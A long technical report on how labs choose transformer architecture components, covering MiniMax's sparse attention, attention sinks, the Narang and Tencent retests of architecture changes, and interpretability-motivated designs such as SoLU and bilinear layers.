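Windowed attention hurt performance only on some long-text tasks, so a developer who looked only at MMLU and MATH would have missed the damage.

Sun thinks the windowed models did badly because they had first trained with full attention. Some heads specialize early in looking things up anywhere in the text, and later training could hardly change them. A model trained with windows from the start might develop differently. That could explain why Xiaomi's results were so much better, although the two companies' models also differ in other ways.

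### Sparse attention in M3 and M4

MiniMax had said it was still working on more efficient attention. On June 1, 2026, seven months after Sun's essay, the company released M3, which uses a new design called MiniMax Sparse Attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

Sparse attention keeps the softmax and the real keys and values, but each token reads only a small part of the text, which the model chooses. In MiniMax's version, a layer does this in four steps:

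1. It computes a short index key for every token, and an index query for each group of heads that shares keys and values.
2. It scores every earlier token by the dot product of index query and index key. It then divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its best token.
3. For each group, it picks the 16 highest-scoring blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
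4. The heads in the group run ordinary softmax attention over those blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens.

At a million tokens, each group therefore reads about 0.2% of the text, but step 2 still processes all of it. The index's computation still grows with the square of the length, although VentureBeat calls the design "sub-quadratic". The index needs much less computation than full attention because it uses 4 index queries per token instead of 64 full ones and has no values to add up. Lai and colleagues report that attention takes 28.4 times less computation at a million tokens. Assuming an index vector of length 128 reproduces that figure. On that assumption, the index accounts for almost 90% of the remaining computation, and the saving can never exceed 32 times.

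Picking the top 16 blocks is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient, so the ordinary loss can't train the index that picks them. MiniMax adds a second loss that trains the index to give high scores to the tokens that the main heads weight most. The model uses full attention for the first 40 billion tokens while the index is trained.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have built other versions of sparse attention. DeepSeek's first version selects individual tokens, and all the heads share one selection. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* describes the version in DeepSeek-V4, which merges the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry before selecting. Layers that use this version alternate with layers that compress the text much more and then attend to all of the compressed text. Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention compresses the index keys instead, to reduce the computation in step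 2.

To test their design, Lai and colleagues trained two 109-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens each, one with full attention and one with sparse attention. The loss curves were nearly identical. The sparse model scored higher on 24 of 30 benchmarks, often by margins small enough to be due to chance. They also converted a model trained with full attention to sparse attention. After extra training on long texts, it averaged 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. It scored 0.6 points lower than full attention on HELMET, another long-text suite. In a smaller test with equal computation, a model that attended to selected blocks predicted agent transcripts better than one with a fixed window.

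This is a better comparison than the one that misled MiniMax in 2025, because the models are larger and the tests include long texts. But it also relies on MMLU and BBH, which had failed to reveal the earlier damage. On a RULER task that requires following a chain of variable assignments, the closest thing to a multi-hop test, the converted model was one point behind. The tests of quality stop at 128,000 tokens, while the advertised speedups are for a million:

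| Comparison at a million tokens | Reading input | Writing output |
|---|---|---|
| M3 against M2 | 9.7 times faster | 15.6 times faster |
| Sparse against full attention in the 109-billion-parameter test model | 14.2 times faster | 7.6 times faster |

The figures in the first row come from a diagram that Skyler Miao, a research lead at MiniMax, posted on May 26, according to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026). In its release announcement, MiniMax rounded them to "more than 9×" and "more than 15x", and put the computation per token at a twentieth of M2's. The second row better isolates the effect of sparse attention, since M3 and M2 differ in many other ways. M2 has more layers than the test model and twice as many key-value heads per layer, so it reads more from memory for each token it writes, which probably explains part of the larger speedup in writing. M2 also accepts at most 192,000 tokens,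 so nobody would have run it at a million tokens.

MiniMax changed its attention again in M4, which it released on December 3, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

| Model | Released | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Linear in 70 of 80 layers |
| M1 | June 2025 | The same |
| M2 | October 2025 | Full in all 62 layers |
| M3 | June 2026 | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers |
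| M4 | December 2026 | A second sparse design in all 68 layers |

This time the reason was hardware. MiniMax says fast memory was a main limit on its research, particularly on the Chinese chips it uses. The new design needs a quarter as much cache per token as the previous one. A layer also predicts which blocks a later layer will use, so the system can keep most of the cache on ordinary solid-state drives and fetch them in time.

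Two of the four reasons for going back to full attention don't apply to sparse attention. It doesn't keep a running matrix that accumulates rounding errors, and it stores ordinary keys and values, so existing software needs fewer changes. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 still uses linear attention in a hybrid design, though, and newer linear designs come closer to softmax attention. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) compares small Llama-style models that differ only in their attention. The test loss of one newer linear design, Mamba-2, was much closer to softmax attention's than to plain linear attention's.

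### Attention sinks

Softmax weights always sum to one, so an attention head can't give every token zero weight. A head that matches closing brackets to opening ones, for example, has nothing to match at most tokens, and spreading its weight over the text would add noise to the residual stream. During training, the head usually learns to put its weight on a token that carries little information, called an attention sink. This is most often the first token, because every later token can attend to it. If the first token has a score of 4 and three others have a score of 0, the first gets 95% of the weight. The sink's value vector is typically small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

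Attention sinks are very common. Lai and colleagues sampled eight heads in each of two layers, and every one put a substantial share of its attention on the first token. The index learned to pick the first block without a rule requiring it. Because nearly every token selected that block, the GPU program had to split up the work of processing it.

Attention sinks, the early tokens that receive a head's unused attention weight, also cause problems for sliding windows. Once the window has moved past the first token, the head can no longer place that weight there. In 2023 Xiao and others found that models' performance collapsed at this point, and that keeping the first few tokens permanently in the window restored it.

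Developers have three main ways to give a head an explicit "off" setting.

A **learned sink** adds one trained number b to the sum in the softmax:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

With a learned sink, the attention weights on real tokens can sum to less than one, and the remaining weight adds nothing to the output. OpenAI used this in gpt-oss, and Xiaomi credits it for the success of its windowed models. Lai and colleagues tried it and dropped it. The learned sink replaced the first token as the sink in some heads but not in others, and predictions did not consistently improve. This result is compatible with Xiaomi's if a learned sink mainly helps layers that can't see the first token, since MiniMax's sparse layers can always select that token.

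An **output gate** leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

output ← sigmoid(W_g h) ⊗ output

A gate can shut off a head's output when that output isn't useful, so the head no longer needs a sink. Qiu and others on Alibaba's Qwen team tested many positions for the gate in 2025. They found that one placed right after attention improved the model and almost eliminated sinks, and Alibaba adopted it in Qwen3-Next.

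**Softpick**, which Zuhri and others proposed in 2025, replaces the softmax itself:

weightᵢ = max(0, exp(sᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |exp(sⱼ) − 1|

The full formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. A token with a score of zero or less gets a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.91, 0 and 0. If every score is negative, the head attends to no tokens. Negative scores still count in the denominator, so training can raise them later. Sigmoid attention, which weighs each token independently, also lets a head attend to no tokens.

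### What these changes did to analysis

To find out where a head gets its information, analysts usually start with its attention weights. Sinks make these weights misleading because the largest weight often falls on a token that contributes nothing. Softpick and learned sinks make the weights easier to interpret, though a learned sink does so only in the heads that use it. If the model has an output gate, analysts also have to check the gate, because it can remove information from a token that the head weighted heavily.

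Sliding windows make analysis a little easier. A windowed head can't attend to anything outside its window, so the analyst can rule out most of a long text, although information from outside the window may have arrived through other layers. Sparse attention rules out even more. In a million-token text, the analyst knows that each head attended directly to at most 2,048 tokens, and which ones. Lai and colleagues plotted the blocks selected by different groups of heads and found that every group selected nearby text and the first block, but each had its own pattern at longer distances.

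But sparse attention also adds a second mechanism to explain. To learn why a head ignored a sentence, an analyst has to study the index, which may have dropped the sentence's block before the head could score it. Gradient-based shortcuts such as attribution patching can't detect this decision, for the same reason that the ordinary loss can't train it. DeepSeek-V4's merged entries make attention even harder to interpret, since an attention weight refers to several tokens at once.

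Linear attention is harder to classify. Without the softmax, each past token's contribution is a simple product, which suits the weight-based methods that work on bilinear layers. However, MiniMax's version adds normalization and gates, and when a head spreads small weights over thousands of tokens, few tokens stand out for an analyst to examine. Grouped-query and latent attention change less. Each query head still has its own pattern of weights, but an analyst can no longer alter one head's keys without affecting the other heads that share them.

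No developer that adopted these designs gives ease of analysis as a reason. MiniMax cites quality, speed, price and, for M4, scarce memory, while Xiaomi cites performance. The closest to an exception is Softpick, whose designers mention interpretability among the areas where it might help, listed after compression and low-precision training. No leading lab appears to have adopted Softpick.

One of MiniMax's experiments suggests that making attention easier to predict can make a model less capable. At first, the loss that trained the index could also change the rest of the model. General benchmark scores slowly fell, and Lai and colleagues think the loss was simplifying the model's attention patterns so that the index could predict them more easily. When they let the loss change only the index, the decline stopped.

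MiniMax also had a commercial use for analysis. When its sliding-window models failed, the developers tried to identify the attention heads that retrieve information from far back, so that they could keep full attention for those heads and use sliding windows for the rest. Sun reports that it was "nearly impossible to discover them all from human priors". If MiniMax had had a reliable way to find those heads, it might have been able to make M2 cheaper without waiting for a new kind of attention.

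## How well controlled tests support these choices

Labs' accounts of their choices don't establish whether they adopt designs because those designs perform better in tests. Two large retests, published five years apart, suggest that test performance is only part of the reason. Controlled tests can rule out bad designs and confirm a few clear improvements, but they can't reliably rank the good designs.

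### Dozens of changes in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had published many changes to the transformer, yet the most widely used models included few of them. To find out why, Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 in Google's T5 code. They fixed the training settings and held either the number of weights or the number of operations roughly constant. They trained each design five times for an eighth of the full length to measure noise and once for the full length, then fine-tuned it on three sets of language tasks. They also trained each design separately to translate English into German.

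The few changes that helped were mostly small ones, such as a new activation function or RMSNorm, or designs that used more weights or ran more slowly. Several others came from the same codebase that the team used for its tests, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the code that other developers don't share. Coding errors seem unlikely to explain the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed them.

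SwiGLU beat ReLU again in the retest, with a final loss of 1.789 against 1.838. The gap of 0.049 nats is close to the 0.041 that Shazeer had measured. But Shazeer co-authored the retest, and the original test used the same kind of model, so the retest was not a fully independent check.

### Tencent's retest

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes and larger models. They trained 20 configurations, a standard Llama-style model and 19 variants, with 1.2 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens each. All 20 used nearly the same amount of computation per step. The team averaged each model's accuracy on 12 benchmarks, then tried 13 of the configurations again at 3 billion parameters. The table shows a selection, with differences from the standard model in percentage points:

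| Change | Difference at 1.2B | z-score at 1.2B | Difference at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | 4.47 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | 3.19 | Training failed |
| Query-key normalization | +0.53 | 2.51 | +1.39 |
| Squared ReLU | +0.49 | 2.36 | +0.93 |
| Query-key normalization and GEGLU | +0.34 | 1.60 | +1.69 |
| GEGLU | +0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Attention residuals | −6.11 | −29.47 | −6.67 |
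| Scalable softmax | −6.21 | −29.94 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −77.68 | −18.03 |

A z-score divides a difference by the noise between runs. Three runs of the standard model with different random seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, an average of 48.29. Their standard deviation is

√[((−0.09)² + (−0.14)² + 0.24²) / 2] ≈ 0.21

or 0.208 before rounding. Softpick scored 49.22, so

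z = (49.22 − 48.29) / 0.208 = 4.47

If a change had no effect, its z-score would still fall outside the range from −2 to 2 about 5% of the time. With 19 changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each p-value by 19. This raises query-key normalization's p-value from 0.012 to 0.23. After the correction, only Softpick and HybridNorm are significant improvements, and HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds.

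Even the evidence for Softpick is weaker than it looks from its z-score, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Zhao and colleagues also compared the three Softpick runs with the three standard ones and got a p-value of 0.0053, which is no longer significant when multiplied by 19 (0.10). The function they tested also differs from the published Softpick. It subtracts 1/n from each softmax weight, where n is the number of tokens, and replaces negative results with zero. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, it gives the first token a weight of 0.51, while the published function gives it 0.91.

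The team retested promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and the seven that finished training all beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven were compared with the same single run of the standard model, so if that run happened to score low, every change would look better than it is. The ranking also changed a good deal. The combination of query-key normalization and GEGLU rose from seventh place to first, while Softpick fell from first to sixth.

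GEGLU's tie with SwiGLU matches Shazeer's result and fits the explanation that labs chose between them by copying. With noise of 0.21 points, a lab would need about 17 runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points between them. That many runs is practical for a model that trains in 16 hours on eight chips, as Tencent's smaller ones did, but not for a frontier model.

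### When loss and benchmarks disagree

Loss is less noisy than benchmark scores. In the 2021 retest, the five short runs of a good design typically differed in loss by less than 0.01 nats. But models with the same loss can differ in what they can do. Narang and colleagues got a final loss of 1.838 with both ReLU and GELU, but the GELU model scored 75.8 on SuperGLUE and the ReLU model 71.7. Across all the designs, the rank correlation between pretraining quality and fine-tuned performance was 0.87 for SuperGLUE and only 0.69 for a question-answering task.

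Tencent found larger gaps between loss and benchmark results. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only about 2.4%, but the benchmark average fell by 16 points. Scalable softmax, which adjusts attention scores to the length of the text, raised the loss by 0.07 nats, and attention residuals raised it by 0.33, yet benchmark scores fell by about 6 points with each. Zhao and colleagues conclude that loss is an especially poor guide for changes to how attention weighs tokens.

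Their example of sigmoid attention has two problems. First, their version divides every weight by the sequence length, 1,024, so a head that finds the right word can pass on only about a thousandth of that word's value. This may be why accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 42% to almost zero. Another version of sigmoid attention might do much better. Second, the benchmark figures are inconsistent, because the paper reports drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 benchmarks, which would lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16. The gap between loss and benchmarks is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

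The Russian company Yandex ran into the same problem while choosing a learning rate and batch size for an 80-billion-parameter model. Its technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), compares how models rank by loss and by benchmark score. Agreement was 42% when Yandex measured loss on held-out training documents, the conventional method. It rose to 94% on a selected set of code, though Yandex had picked code datasets partly because they agreed with programming benchmarks. A lab can make loss a better guide by measuring it on different text, but it needs benchmark results to choose that text.

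### Attention residuals and the objection about tuning

The main objection to both retests is that the researchers didn't tune the settings for each design. A new design may need a different learning rate or a different starting point for its weights. The standard transformer has an advantage because developers have spent years finding settings that suit it.

Narang and colleagues replied that a really useful change should work without special settings. They also tried tuning one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two beat their first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard model had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps. This is only one case, but it shows that tuning doesn't always bring a design level with the standard model. Zhao and colleagues add that tuning each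 design separately would make it hard to tell a better design from a better-tuned one.

Still, training settings can matter as much as the changes being tested. When Yandex halved its batch size and adjusted the learning rate to match, its average benchmark score rose by 0.46 points, about as much as Tencent measured for query-key normalization. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares several linear attention designs in models with 350 million parameters and finds that none is best overall. One had the lowest loss with the optimizer Muon, while another trained fastest with the more common AdamW. The paper concludes that such comparisons mean little unless researchers record the scale, optimizer and learning rate along with the result.

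Attention residuals are the hardest case for Tencent's method. They replace the plain sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted mix, whose weights the model computes for each token. The Chinese developer Moonshot introduced them in March 2026 and reported that a version that groups layers into blocks reached the same loss as a standard model trained with 1.25 times the compute. Raschka's *attention residuals* describes a separate experiment in which Moonshot trained two models based on its 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. Moonshot reported that the one with attention residuals scored 74.6 on MMLU, against 73.5 for the one without.

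In Tencent's test the same idea lost 6 points. Zhao and colleagues say they checked their code line by line against Moonshot's description, and suggest that the method doesn't help small models that lack mixture-of-experts layers. But their formula is not quite the original. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) gives Moonshot's weights as

weight of output i ∝ exp(w · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

where vᵢ is an earlier layer's output and w is a vector that the reading layer learns. Tencent divides the score in the exponent by the square root of the model's width, which is about 45. The learned vector has to become 45 times as long before a layer can favor one earlier output as strongly. Tencent also starts w at small random values, whereas *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) starts it at zero. That probably matters little, because the division keeps the first scores close to zero anyway.

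Slow learning of the weights wouldn't explain such a large failure, though. If all the weights were equal, each layer would receive the average of the earlier outputs instead of their sum. The RMSNorm at the start of the layer removes that difference in scale, so the layer would work from the same input as in a standard model. A model that never learned useful weights should therefore perform about as well as the standard one. Tencent's model was 0.33 nats worse, about seven times the gap between ReLU and SwiGLU in the 2021 retest. This suggests a problem with the implementation or the training settings, not just a lack of benefit at small scale.

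Yandex's results also favor Moonshot's method, attention residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, attention residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 nats and raised scores by 3 points on a hard knowledge test and 4.9 points on school mathematics. Yandex then adopted them. Moonshot used them in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The announcement, *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026), reports that the model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but that figure combines the effects of several changes to the architecture, data and training.

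A negative result in one codebase is therefore weak evidence against a design. When researchers first try an analyzable design, part of the performance penalty they measure may come from settings that suit the standard model better.

### Hardware, inherited recipes and failed runs

Tests find little difference between many designs, so labs often choose between them for other reasons. One is how well a design suits the available chips and software. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote that an idea can win for this reason even if another idea is better, which she called the hardware lottery. As a small example, BigScience chose GELU over SwiGLU because SwiGLU's layer width didn't suit its GPUs.

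A developer that wants an unusual design badly enough can write the software it lacks. The linear attention in Kimi K3 doesn't work with conventional prefix caching, so Moonshot wrote software for it and contributed the code to a widely used open-source project. AI may also be making such software easier to write. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimizing GPU programs. If that becomes normal, a lack of fast software will be less of a disadvantage for unusual designs, including those that are easier to analyze.

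Developers also inherit most of their choices. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it trained its small model SmolLM3, advises developers to start from a proven architecture. Alibaba started from Llama's design for its first Qwen models, Meta from Llama 2's for Llama 3, and Moonshot from DeepSeek-V3's for Kimi K2. Others have already found settings that work for a familiar design and ways it can fail. Hugging Face then follows the rule "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps," testing one change at a time and keeping those that help.

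Testing takes a lot of compute even for a small model. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, many of them on a model with a billion parameters that took a day and a half to train on eight GPUs. Ablations and debugging used 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. A team can't test everything, and architecture may not be the most useful thing to test. When Yandex changed its data mixture, its model's average score rose by 3.9 points. The new architecture then added 1.7 points, and new training settings added 0.5. Each of these tests used 2 trillion tokens.

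The cost of failure is another reason for caution. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at scale. The restart and debugging used a sixth as many GPU hours as the main run. Yandex saw a sudden jump in loss that had not appeared in its smaller models, and the way it looked for a cure shows how small a cost can rule out a design:

- Clipping SwiGLU's values, much as OpenAI does in gpt-oss, lowered benchmark scores. DeepSeek had found no such harm from clamping.
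- Replacing SwiGLU with GLU, alongside a gated form of RMSNorm, kept the activations stable but also lowered scores.
- Combining the gated RMSNorm with attention residuals worked without lowering scores, but made training about 5% slower.

Yandex turned down all three and instead added a penalty on large outputs from the expert layers, which solved the problem without a measurable loss of quality or the 5% slowdown. The team did base this choice on measurements, and a 5% slowdown was enough to make it look for a faster solution.

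### Do near-ties leave room for an analyzable design?

The optimistic argument for analyzable designs assumes that many designs perform alike, and the retests support this. Seven of Tencent's 19 changes performed within noise of the standard model at 1.2 billion parameters, and GEGLU has performed about as well as SwiGLU in three separate experiments. But these results help the case for an analyzable design only if that design also performs as well as the alternatives.

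The bilinear layer comes close. It appears in the 2021 retest under the name LiGLU:

| Measure | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after an eighth of training, five runs | 2.182 | 2.149 | 2.127 |
| Final loss, one run | 1.838 | 1.798 | 1.789 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.66 | 75.34 | 76.00 |
| WebQuestions | 23.02 | 24.34 | 24.34 |
| English–German translation | 26.62 | 26.53 | 27.02 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.59 | 3.53 |

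The bilinear layer got about four fifths of SwiGLU's improvement in final loss over ReLU, and it ran slightly faster. Its final loss was also lower than ReGLU's 1.803, but labs use SwiGLU, so matching ReGLU isn't enough. In the short runs, the bilinear layer trailed SwiGLU by 0.022 nats, several times the spread of either. The final gap between them was 0.009 nats, which would correspond to about 10% more compute on NVIDIA's scaling curve, if that curve applied to such a small model. Yandex looked for an alternative to a fix that needed half as much extra compute.

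A lab might not notice a penalty of that size. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same standard model on two brands of chip, the losses differed by 0.015 nats, although the benchmark averages were almost identical. But penalties too small to detect in one comparison can add up. If a lab replaced four parts with analyzable versions and each raised the loss by 0.01 nats, the total increase would nearly cancel the gain from switching from ReLU to SwiGLU.

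The tie also has to hold in the full-sized model, and HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters shows that it may not. Hugging Face says that developers can confidently reject a change that hurts a small model, but need to test a helpful change for longer and in models closer to the final size. By this rule, a lab can discard an analyzable design after a small test but needs longer, larger tests before adopting it. Attention residuals show that even the rejections can be mistaken.

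When two designs perform equally well, other advantages may decide between them. In a test of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, grouped-query attention performed as well as full multi-head attention. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that the company chose the grouped-query version because it needs a much smaller cache. An analyzable layer that matched SwiGLU's quality but needed more memory would be rejected for the same reason.

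Hugging Face's rule allows a change that leaves performance about the same if it brings another meaningful benefit, such as faster inference, lower memory use or better stability. Ease of analysis could also count, but only for a developer that already wants it. If performance is tied and the change brings no such benefit, a lab following the rule would keep the part it already uses.

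## Activation functions designed for analysis: SoLU and bilinear layers

Two kinds of feed-forward layer perform nearly as well as standard ones and may be easier to analyze. Researchers at Anthropic designed SoLU in 2022 to give neurons clearer meanings. The bilinear layer is older, but since 2023 several researchers have argued that people can work out what it computes from its weights, without having to interpret its neurons. Experiments with both layers show fairly directly what a lab would give up by changing a single part to make a model easier to analyze.

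### How SoLU discourages shared neurons

GELU is nearly the same as z · sigmoid(1.7z), where the sigmoid depends on one neuron's input at a time. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the inputs to all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x ⊗ softmax(x)

For x = (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 114.6. Dividing by the sum gives softmax values of 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024. Multiplying these by x gives the SoLU output, (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). The large values have reduced each 1 to 0.02, whereas GELU would have left it at 0.84.

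SoLU also shrinks features that the model spreads over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which is nearly as long, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. Training should therefore tend to give each important feature its own neuron.

If superposition lowers the loss, a function that discourages it should make the model worse. SoLU on its own did, and a model with it performed about as well as a standard model 30–50% smaller. When Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, the model no longer performed worse. They trained pairs of models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, one standard and one with SoLU and the extra LayerNorm. At every size, the SoLU model performed like a standard model within 5% of its size, and most differences in loss were within 0.01 nats.

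The two designs also did about equally well on seven sets of benchmark tasks, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. Elhage and colleagues did not tune any settings for SoLU, so they may have slightly underestimated its performance.

But "Softmax Linear Units" compared SoLU with a model similar to GPT-3, which has ungated feed-forward layers. SwiGLU beat ungated layers by about 0.04 nats in Shazeer's test. A lab that uses SwiGLU today would probably lose performance by switching to SoLU, unless someone found a gated version of SoLU that worked as well as SwiGLU.

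### Do SoLU's neurons make more sense?

To measure the benefit, three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron they read about 20 passages that activated it strongly, in which colored highlighting marked the words responsible. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. If they found one, they marked the neuron as interpretable. They rated 60 neurons from each model:

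| Models | Interpretable neurons, standard | Interpretable neurons, SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Four sizes from 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

In the smaller models, the gain is too large to be chance, since it was measured on 240 neurons of each kind. In the largest model, the percentages correspond to 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, and chance could easily produce a difference of five. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in a large model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognize in two minutes. Another possibility is that SoLU works less well in deep models. They could not tell which explanation was right.

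The extra LayerNorm may have produced part of the gain. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two designs.

SoLU helped the researchers find neurons they could interpret. They had made almost no progress on the first feed-forward layers of ordinary models, but in the early layers of SoLU models they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a middle layer, one neuron responded to numbers only when the numbers counted people. Another neuron, in a model with only one layer, responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Because the model had no later layers, they could check that interpretation against the neuron's output weights, which raised the probability of more base64-like strings.

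### Features hidden by the extra LayerNorm

The LayerNorm that restored SoLU's performance also undid much of what SoLU was for. Compare a feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), with a feature spread over three, (2, 2, 2, 0):

| | One neuron | Three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.64, 0.64, 0.64, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73) |

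After SoLU, the first vector is more than three times as long as the second. LayerNorm makes them equally long, so the model no longer pays for spreading the feature out. In fact the sum in the softmax cancels completely:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x ⊗ eˣ)

The exponential still lets a large value suppress smaller ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that their models have two tiers of features. Features in the first tier would have their own neurons and dominate whenever they occur. Those in the second would share neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is present.

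One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting wasn't blind, so the result could be biased, but the group thought the effect too striking to dismiss.

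This is a serious problem for the ratings, because the raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives the values after it. An analyst could find a clear meaning for every neuron and still miss features that the model uses. Gwern's worry about designs that only look analyzable applies here. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that SoLU could create "a false sense that one understands all the features", but considered it an improvement because it let them understand more features than before.

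"Softmax Linear Units" also treats the LayerNorm result as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm allowed it again. If that explanation is right, SoLU matched the baseline partly because it no longer discouraged superposition, which was how it was supposed to make models easier to analyze.

The researchers later added a note saying they had also lost confidence in their measure. A neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active, and the raters saw only strong activations. A design that makes strong activations cleaner will therefore score well even if weak ones still mix several meanings. They now say the measure is probably a poor guide for designing models whose neurons each have a single meaning.

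### What became of SoLU

Anthropic's group then tried stricter designs, including one that allowed only a single active neuron per layer at a time. When even those neurons had several meanings, Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (Anthropic, 2023) demonstrated sparse autoencoders on a model with a single ReLU layer of 512 neurons. Anthropic needed this model only for research, so a performance penalty would hardly have mattered, but it still didn't use SoLU.

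Other researchers can study SoLU in small public models. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, uploaded a one-layer model to a Hugging Face repository, *SoLU* (2022), in October of that year. No commercial model is known to use SoLU, but Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's architecture.

### Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed bilinear layers so that analysts could study how a layer builds new features from its inputs. They would not need to interpret each neuron or list a large model's features, of which there may be exponentially many.

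Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two projections of the input x. If w and v are the unit's two rows of weights, its output is

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The analyst chooses an output direction of interest, such as the one that raises the score for "Paris". Unit a contributes to that direction with some weight cₐ, so the layer's total output in that direction is

xᵀBx, where B = Σₐ cₐwₐvₐᵀ

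The entry of B in row i and column j shows how strongly the product of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ affects the output. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the analyst can replace B with the average of B and its transpose without changing the output. The result is a symmetric matrix, which always has real eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors eᵢ at right angles to one another. The output then becomes a sum of squares:

xᵀBx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)²

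Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. A pattern with a large positive eigenvalue raises the output, and one with a large negative eigenvalue lowers it. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, the analyst can ignore most of the patterns.

For example, suppose a layer has one unit, which computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Its weights are w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), so

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1 of wvᵀ** | 1 | −1 |
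| **Row 2 of wvᵀ** | 1 | −1 |

Averaging this matrix with its transpose cancels the entries off the diagonal:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1 of B** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 2 of B** | 0 | −1 |

The eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1, so the output is x₁² − x₂². The first input raises the output and the second lowers it. The eigenvectors show that the inputs don't interact, although they appear to in the weights because both projections mix them.

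This description holds for every possible input, which would not be true if the layer had an activation function. If the layer applied ReLU to x₁ − x₂, for example, the input (3, 1) would still give 8, but (1, 3) would give 0 instead of −8. The analyst would need B for inputs where x₁ is larger and a matrix of zeros for the rest. A layer with many ReLU gates needs a different matrix for each combination of open and closed gates. In SwiGLU the gates vary continuously, so in effect the matrix changes with every input.

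### Eigenvectors in image models

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small handwritten-digit classifiers with one bilinear layer. For each digit they computed B and drew its eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. An important negative eigenvector responded to an upward curve at the top right, which suggests a different digit.

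In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only the top 10 of a network's 300 eigenvectors per digit, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%. When they retrained the network from a new random start, the most important eigenvectors were similar.

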